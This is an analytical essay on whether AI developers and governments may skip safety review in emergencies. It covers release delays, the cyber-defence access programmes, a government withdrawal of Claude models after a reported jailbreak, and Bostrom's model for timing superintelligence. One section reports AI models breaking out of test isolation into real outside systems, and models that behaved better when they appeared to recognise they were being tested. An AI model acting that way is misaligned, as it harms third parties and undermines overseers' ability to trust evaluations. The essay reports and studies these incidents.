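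Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly described Anthropic's six-week delay as a delay to training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to a release. Johnson also quotes Amodei on separate release delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year.

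Amodei rejects the argument for releasing first, at least in its simplest form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy means setting an example that job candidates and customers will push other companies to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His case depends on Anthropic being able to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

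OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety limits the same day in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and said OpenAI's own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### Could they afford to wait?

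The race model predicts that a company with a lead will use some of it for safety, so a delay by a leading company does not refute the model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the next stage of their training, as it might have done anyway, and outsiders can't tell. Better protection against theft also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because a stolen model would wipe out its lead.

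OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 partly because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. After the Hugging Face break-in, releasing a model that ignored its limits might also have hurt the company more than waiting would. The decision could still have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to take its customers. The launch of GPT-4o, a day before Google's conference, is closer to that situation, and OpenAI appears to have hurried it. That comparison is also uncertain, because the company now has new managers and stricter rules.

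The delays do weaken a more practical version of the argument, that competition leaves no time for outside review. Outside evaluators of earlier models typically had between three days and three weeks. A company that can postpone training for six weeks, or a release from October to November, can't easily claim that it has no time for a three-week review. If it makes that claim about a particular model, it should be able to name the rival, explain how it knows the rival is close, and say why the public would be worse off if the rival released first.

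A company would have a better argument if it were slightly behind a careless rival that was about to release something far more powerful. No company has publicly shown that it was in that position in 2026. If one ever is, OpenAI's clause would not apply until the rival had released its model, while Anthropic's policy would leave the choice to the company's leaders.

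## Cyberattacks and the case for giving defenders AI early

Another, less selfish reason for AI companies to hurry is that criminals and hostile governments may soon have AI models that are very good at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives the people who protect computer systems an advantage that may not last. OpenAI argues that defenders should use this time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools.

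Defenders' head start could be short. In *The Defender's Window*, an August essay, Brockman noted that other companies had published the weights of models whose hacking skills were only a few months behind the best. Their developers can't cut off criminals who use these models. Later that month, more than 150 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, joined OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread in the coming months.

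In the invented hospital story, the attack has already begun. People who talk about a defender's window want to act before an attack begins, so they should have time for at least some review. The two largest programmes suggest that they mostly have that time.

### Who gets the models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale. It gave access to a dozen large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations, and later to about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens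 Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted users and set up three levels of access.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. On Daybreak Blue, approved defenders use the company's general models without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. On Daybreak Red, they can also use models trained for security work, which refuse much less often. OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its filters and 2.0 per cent on Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent on Red. For these requests, nearly all the difference came from training rather than from removing the filters.

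OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their accounts and limits them to approved uses. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes NATO's use of the models.

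Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability and rated it below "Critical", the company's top risk level. OpenAI had also let US and British government testing centres evaluate an earlier version, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Days before the launch, it had delayed another model, Astra, because that model reached Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A company that wanted to skip review could have claimed that defenders needed its best model at once, but OpenAI gave them a weaker model that it had already tested.

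Glasswing and Daybreak are therefore limited releases that loosen the safeguards against misuse for a narrower group of people but don't skip the tests. Some of Daybreak's protections arrived late, however. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, it said it would publish a full safety report later and improve its monitoring in the coming weeks. It gave individual users until September to start logging in with physical security keys.

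A restricted list also protects less as it gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting a criminal use its account. The chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and about 86 per cent with 2,000. Monitoring can limit the damage, and most of the 2,000 might not have access to the least restricted models, but the risk still grows as the company adds defenders.

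### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The prediction in the August letter was therefore broadly right, and the crisis is real.

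But the NCSC also said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though they were not new in kind. Good security practice, it said, would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This weakens the claim that only a new model would help, because good practice consists of measures such as installing updates promptly, asking for more than a password at login and keeping backups, none of which requires a frontier model.

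OpenAI could reply that organisations have neglected such measures for decades, often because they have too few staff, and that AI could now do some of the work. Brockman asked ChatGPT to examine his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But he used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public, so his example is a good reason to use existing models more widely, not to release new ones sooner.

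A better reply is that the NCSC could only count past attacks. The next models may find flaws that good practice can't guard against, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests. This is probably the strongest case for giving defenders special access, but it isn't clear how much the special models add. On OpenAI's test of finding flaws and reporting them clearly, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders need to know which flaws an attacker could exploit, but an improvement mainly in exploiting flaws is a better reason to restrict the model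 than to release it early.

Review also takes up little of the window. If open models catch up in six months, a three-week review uses about 12 per cent of that time, and repairing the flaws takes far longer than the review.

### Thousands of flaws reported, hundreds repaired

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November, by his count, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added more than 4,600 entries and marked 15 more as fixed.

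The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which showed that maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws the company had reported to them, or about 12 per cent. The 629 includes flaws they repaired without replying to Anthropic. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

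Even 629 repairs is a small number for a programme that depends on speed. The Cloud Security Alliance put the count at 97 on 22 May. If both counts measure the same thing, maintainers repaired about three flaws a day between May and November, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the rest. Some of the reports will prove mistaken, which would shorten the queue, but Anthropic keeps adding more.

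The main shortage is of people to check possible flaws. Anthropic said in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and that its staff had checked about 6,000. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them and now check them themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws. Six described minor ones, and he had not finished assessing the other nine. Each mistaken report takes time he could have spent on a real flaw.

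OpenAI tries to do more of the work before it contacts anyone. It works with the security company Trail of Bits to check the flaws its models find, then to write and test repairs for the maintainers to accept or reject. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 repairs written and 458 accepted. The accepted repairs amount to about 24 per cent of the issues, twice Anthropic's share, although the two companies count differently.

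Repairs are easier when the people who find a flaw also control the software. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. When such a period ends, the finder usually publishes the details. This puts useful pressure on maintainers, but it also informs attackers if the flaw is still unrepaired.

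Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, so the count is weak evidence either way. The slow repairs are better evidence. Early access clearly helps large companies that can act on what a model finds, but for a volunteer with 40 unread reports, a stronger model would mostly lengthen the queue.

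### Models that broke into real systems during tests

The incidents of summer 2026 make it harder to claim that these models will do less harm than they prevent. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards for a test of their hacking skills. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that the models' instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned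 and reckless. Meta and Google each confirmed an incident of their own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AISI replayed the test in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so a false belief that it was in a simulation, caused by its instructions, may not explain the attacks. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that someone was testing them, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

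Checking customers' identities does not address this kind of fault. Defenders may also use the models on live networks, with looser safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI now advises them to keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before a model takes them.

All these incidents happened in tests, so they are not evidence that anyone in Glasswing or Daybreak has caused similar harm. They are a reason to avoid careless testing, which is presumably more likely when testers have to hurry.

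OpenAI says it trained its next security model to stay within the limits researchers set. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the model on 5 November, with a safety report. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers. Defenders had to wait almost three months after GPT-5.6-Cyber for a model with this training. If the training works outside tests, the wait was probably worthwhile.

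### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government hurriedly acted to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version of the model, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, restricted to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

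That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

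*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours before the order. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

The government disclosed very little evidence. Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic says officials described a possible jailbreak only orally. Anthropic then obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all the models the company tried, at least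 eight, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product. It says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were very strong, but neither the centre's results nor Amazon's report appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the government knew something more worrying.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although American law had not required approval for its release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome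 a fragile truce.

Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a weakness in safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly lacked. Their loss was probably modest, since they had used the model for only three days and still had Anthropic's older ones. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the flaws they would have found in that time. The shutdown also had a more lasting effect. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from people writing and debugging software.

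The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal. Another official could therefore issue a similar order, and it is unclear whether a court would block it.

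### Judging an emergency withdrawal

Most of the criticisms of ticking-bomb reasoning apply to this shutdown. Officials acted on a company's report, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked it. They could have taken the milder step of asking Anthropic to block the technique, as it later did. They also had more time than they supposed. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could perhaps have checked this almost as fast.

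Luban's worry about practices also applies here. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a new model, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. Officials could also abuse a power to withdraw products without giving reasons. The order came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Rasser notes that some would call the order retaliation. His own argument does not rely on this. He argues that even a sound technical case should go through a proper process.

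But a withdrawal is usually easier to reverse than a deployment. The government could restore Fable 5 within three weeks, whereas the harm from a faulty model may be permanent. Stopping a model three days after its launch also returns people to the situation they were in the week before. Officials can therefore reasonably suspend a new model on weaker evidence than they would need to deploy one without review.

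How much weaker depends on the harm on each side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown deprives the public of 1 unit of benefit a day, and that a serious jailbreak would do 50 units of harm a day. Leaving aside the effect of the precedent, officials should suspend the model if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 2 per cent. On 12 June they could sensibly have thought it was. If testers then found that older models could do the same things, the chance might fall to 1 per cent, and officials should restore the model the next day. So the evidence could justify the first day of the shutdown but not the other 17.

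Cutting off access to a model becomes riskier once people depend on it. If a water company's staff are using it to fight off an attack, suddenly losing it could be as dangerous as a serious jailbreak. An order to cut off access could exempt such users from the start or give them a few days to switch to another model. The government did exempt some Mythos 5 users, but only after two weeks.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would check claims like Amazon's and have emergency powers designed for AI, with remedies proportionate to the problem. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and open process. Such an agency could have suspended Fable 5 for a day while testing the jailbreak, and let the defenders keep Mythos 5.

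## The argument that delaying superintelligence costs lives

Each emergency so far had a particular cause, such as a virus, a war or an attack on computers. But about 170,000 people die every day without any crisis, mostly from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could prevent most of those deaths, then people it could have saved would die on every day spent making it safer, and its developers could justify hurrying without a crisis.

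The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the 2013 race model, has written the most careful version of this argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He often favours an early one, which surprised some readers because he is best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. However, the idea was already in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, notes that counting only present people "favors speed".

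### Surgery for a dying patient

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may live several more months without an operation. The chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will be available soon.

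Heart surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette because people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. The comparison is still imperfect because a heart surgeon can say how many earlier patients died, and nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. A heart patient can also refuse the operation, while individuals could not opt out of a superintelligence that others launched.

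Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations, and stranger questions such as whether we live in a simulation, for later work.

### Now or never

His simplest model has only two choices: launch immediately or never. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, a person could expect to live roughly 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007).

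Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The first limit is so high partly because the model rules out waiting. A patient who must have surgery today or never might sensibly accept a terrible surgeon, but would wait a week for a good one if that were possible.

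### How long to wait

People benefit from superintelligence only if they live to see the launch and the launch goes well. Let m be the share of people who die each year, and P the chance that launching now would kill everyone. In a year of waiting, a share m of the population dies and loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. The survivors gain from whatever fall in P the year's safety work achieves. Ignoring discounting and the years people live in the meantime, waiting pays as long as

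yearly fall in P > m × (1 − P)

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and yearly mortality is 0.9 per cent. Waiting is better if the risk is falling by more than 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, percentage points a year. The developers should wait if another year of work would cut the risk to 19 per cent, but launch if it would cut it only to 19.5 per cent. So a risk far below 97 per cent can still be a good reason to wait.

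In his own timing model, Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch, and he assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. At 10 per cent a year, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year. He sets the annual death rate at 1 in 40 (2.5 per cent) to match the 40 years of remaining life. The table gives some of his undiscounted results, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on the online forum LessWrong.

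| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

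In the model, a higher starting risk generally means a longer wait. The wait is short if safety progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Under the model, the best choice is therefore to launch at once when the risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, even though everyone then has an even chance of dying.

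The results also depend on how people value distant years. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 8 months when people value future years as much as present ones. If they value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch immediately. If people also care less about adding years to an already long life, the best wait is 1.1 years.

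Discounting favours a longer wait because it reduces the value of the years of life that superintelligence might add. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. With those values, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Some philosophers think future life shouldn't be discounted this way, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. But anyone who quotes the 97 per cent figure should mention that it assumes no discounting.

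### A pause at the point of review

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work always goes at the same speed. He expects the fastest progress just after a superintelligent system becomes possible, when researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario that point is five years away, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once the system is possible, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, which removes roughly 30 per cent of the remaining risk. The rate is 25 per cent for the following year, and after that progress is slow. With discounting and some aversion to risk, the best pause is about 9 months if the risk today is 20 per cent, and 2.2 years if it is 80 per cent.

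If the developers could also choose how quickly to reach that point, their best choice in the model at a 20 per cent risk would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In another version, nobody knows the risk, but researchers can run tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Decision-makers launch sooner if the system passes and wait longer if it fails. In the scenario just described, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average chance of disaster from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the average outcome in all eight scenarios that Bostrom tries.

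The paper gives little support for skipping a safety review. Outside evaluators of AI models usually get three weeks or less, and about 3.6 million people die worldwide in three weeks. But at a 20 per cent risk and 0.9 per cent annual mortality, a three-week delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by as little as 0.04 percentage points. At Bostrom's higher death rate, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.12 points. These numbers are illustrative, but any serious review should be able to achieve that much.

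The paper makes a stronger case against a long moratorium, particularly one that starts before there is anything to test. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, computers might keep improving so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

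### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent any future people from existing, and Bostrom's model gives this no weight. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. He also suggested asking politicians about a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any of them would call it a catastrophe, though much less is wrong with it on a strict person-affecting view.

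Bostrom answered that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth working out, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

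Even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years on average, and by Bostrom's formula the chance of extinction would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Since most people presumably care at least that much about humanity's survival, the shorter waits in the table are a poor guide to what they would choose.

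Bostrom says clearly that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expects people to quote the surgery comparison and the slogan about harbours anyway, as vague support for going faster. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the paper's abstract in a 2026 post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract contains both phrases, though Bostrom also says there whose interests he counts.

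### Whether anyone agreed to the operation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he would want the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, had already illustrated the problem with a taxi driver at a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should refuse, though the driver at least asks for their consent. Häggström accepts that the medical standard of consent cannot simply be extended to the whole world, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. He therefore asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk.

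Kulveit made a related objection, that Bostrom's analysis lets a planner decide when the patient has surgery. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. That is fair, but the surgery comparison is appealing in large part because a patient can refuse, and no one could opt out of a launch that might kill everybody.

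Bostrom's defenders could answer that dying people haven't consented to a delay either. Neither choice can have everyone's agreement. But exposing a healthy person to a new danger is morally different from failing to cure someone's disease, so those who want to launch have more reason to ask first than those who want to delay.

### Different risks for different people

Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date differs between people, partly because the death rate m in the simple rule varies greatly with age. If an 80-year-old has a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year and the risk is 20 per cent, waiting a year is in her interest only if it lowers the risk by more than 4 points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a fall of 0.06 points is enough. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose, so he thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

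He considers the opposite view, that people who have reached about 70 have already had a full life and would gain little from living longer. He thinks this seems plausible mainly because old people today are often ill and lonely, which successful superintelligence would change.

All this assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten got it and the rest still had 40 years to live, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent. But nine-tenths of humanity would bear that risk without gaining any years of life.

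A commenter on LessWrong took the problem with averages further. The now-or-never model gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that people may reasonably object to such unequal outcomes. His reply is sensible, but it means the 97 per cent limit does not establish whether a launch is justified.

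### Estimates that nobody can check

Häggström also objects that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk. He thinks it is well above 10 per cent, while others think it is much lower. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 51 per cent. Bostrom models a single launch, though he recognises that the real process may be more gradual. Luban's distinction between one act and a practice therefore applies to AI releases too.

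The speed of safety progress is even harder to estimate, and the table is very sensitive to it. Bostrom advises readers to look at the general pattern, in which long waits are rare, and not to dwell on particular numbers.

But the pattern depends partly on a death rate that is too high for the next few years. The model's rate of 2.5 per cent a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of the people alive. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas the world's population is fairly young and most deaths among people now living are decades away.

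With a death rate of 0.9 per cent in his formula, the best wait rises from 8 months to about nine and a half years, again assuming a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. That rate would be too low over many decades, but the choice between launching now and waiting ten years depends mainly on how many people die in those ten years. The best wait would probably change less in the versions where safety progress soon slows down, since waiting longer achieves little in them.

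Bostrom also treats death as the worst possible result. He notes that a badly aligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a launch less dangerous than the model assumes. But some of his readers fear that a few people or machines could use such a system to permanently enslave everyone else, which might be worse than death.

### A bomb that never stops ticking

A ticking bomb harms no one until it explodes, and then it is too late to save its victims. When deaths are steady, about as many people die on each day of waiting as on the day before, and it never becomes too late to help those still alive. Developers can therefore keep weighing the deaths during another week of delay against what they would learn in that time. They can also decide to stop waiting, whereas they could not undo a launch that killed everyone.

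A person with a month to live does face a deadline, because a cure that arrives in two months is useless to them. This is the best reason to call the present an emergency, and it applies to about 170,000 people every day. But their deadlines differ, and some people will be close to death whenever superintelligence is launched. This kind of emergency has existed throughout history, so any exception to safety review based on it would be permanent, like the exceptions that Hegseth bases on a race with no end.

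Superintelligence may also not be the only way to save these people. Several of Bostrom's readers asked about anti-ageing medicine and cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom replied that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that progress on ageing has been slow. But he accepts in his paper that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years.

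### Andreessen's accusation of murder

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument without the calculations. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", quoted by Fortune (2023), says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would soon be a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI.

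Andreessen is right that delaying a useful technology can kill people, as the slow arrival of COVID-19 tests probably did. But he applies this to every delay, regardless of its length or purpose, while a pause is often the best choice in Bostrom's models. Another article in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, which his claim leaves out, and whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. Hospitals could still use AI to read scans during a pause on the most powerful general systems.

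Calling the delay murder, as Andreessen does, also changes who is to blame. The culprit might be a tester who asks for another three weeks, rather than the man who planted the bomb in the ticking-bomb story.

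## Emergency exceptions written into law

In most of the cases so far, the people who wanted to skip a review also decided whether to allow it. A law can give that decision to someone else, or at least make the people who skipped the review answer for it later. Legal scholars have debated three ways of doing this for torture: permission in advance, a defence in court afterwards, and open disobedience that the public later forgives or punishes.

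### Permission, excuse and open disobedience

Alan Dershowitz's torture warrants are the best-known example of advance permission. In his 2002 article "Want to Torture? Get a Warrant", he wrote that interrogators would have to show an absolute need for immediate information to save lives, and probable cause to believe that the suspect had that information and would not reveal it. Probable cause, the standard for an ordinary search warrant, is far below the certainty that Mayerfeld demands, but a judge could apply it within hours.

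Dershowitz expects warrants to reduce torture because a judge would check decisions that interrogators now make alone. It is hard to predict how strict the judges would be. The secret American court that approves spying on suspected foreign agents received nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012 and refused about a dozen. Its defenders say officials often narrowed or withdrew weak requests before a judge ruled on them.

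A warrant also sets the strongest precedent, because it makes the act lawful. Justice Robert Jackson warned of this in his 1944 dissent, when the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He wrote that a military order lasts no longer than the emergency, but once a court has approved it, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

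A necessity defence does not authorise an act in advance. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, includes this defence but limits it for people who carelessly caused the emergency. Courts can still convict them of crimes of negligence. A similar rule for AI would count against an agency that had years to test a model for repairing hospital software but never did.

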